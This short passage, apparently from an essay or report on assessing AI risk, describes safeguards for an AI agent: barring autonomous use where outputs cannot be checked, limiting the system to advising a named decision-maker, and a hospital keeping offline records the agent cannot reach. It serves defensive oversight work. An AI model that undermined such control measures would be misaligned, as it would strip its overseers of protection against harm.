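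For harms like these, the assessor needs a reason for confidence that does not depend on waiting to see whether they occur. Konrad and colleagues would not permit autonomous use where nobody can credibly check the outputs, but would still let the system advise a named person who makes the decision. The hospital could also keep an offline copy of its records that the agent cannot reach.
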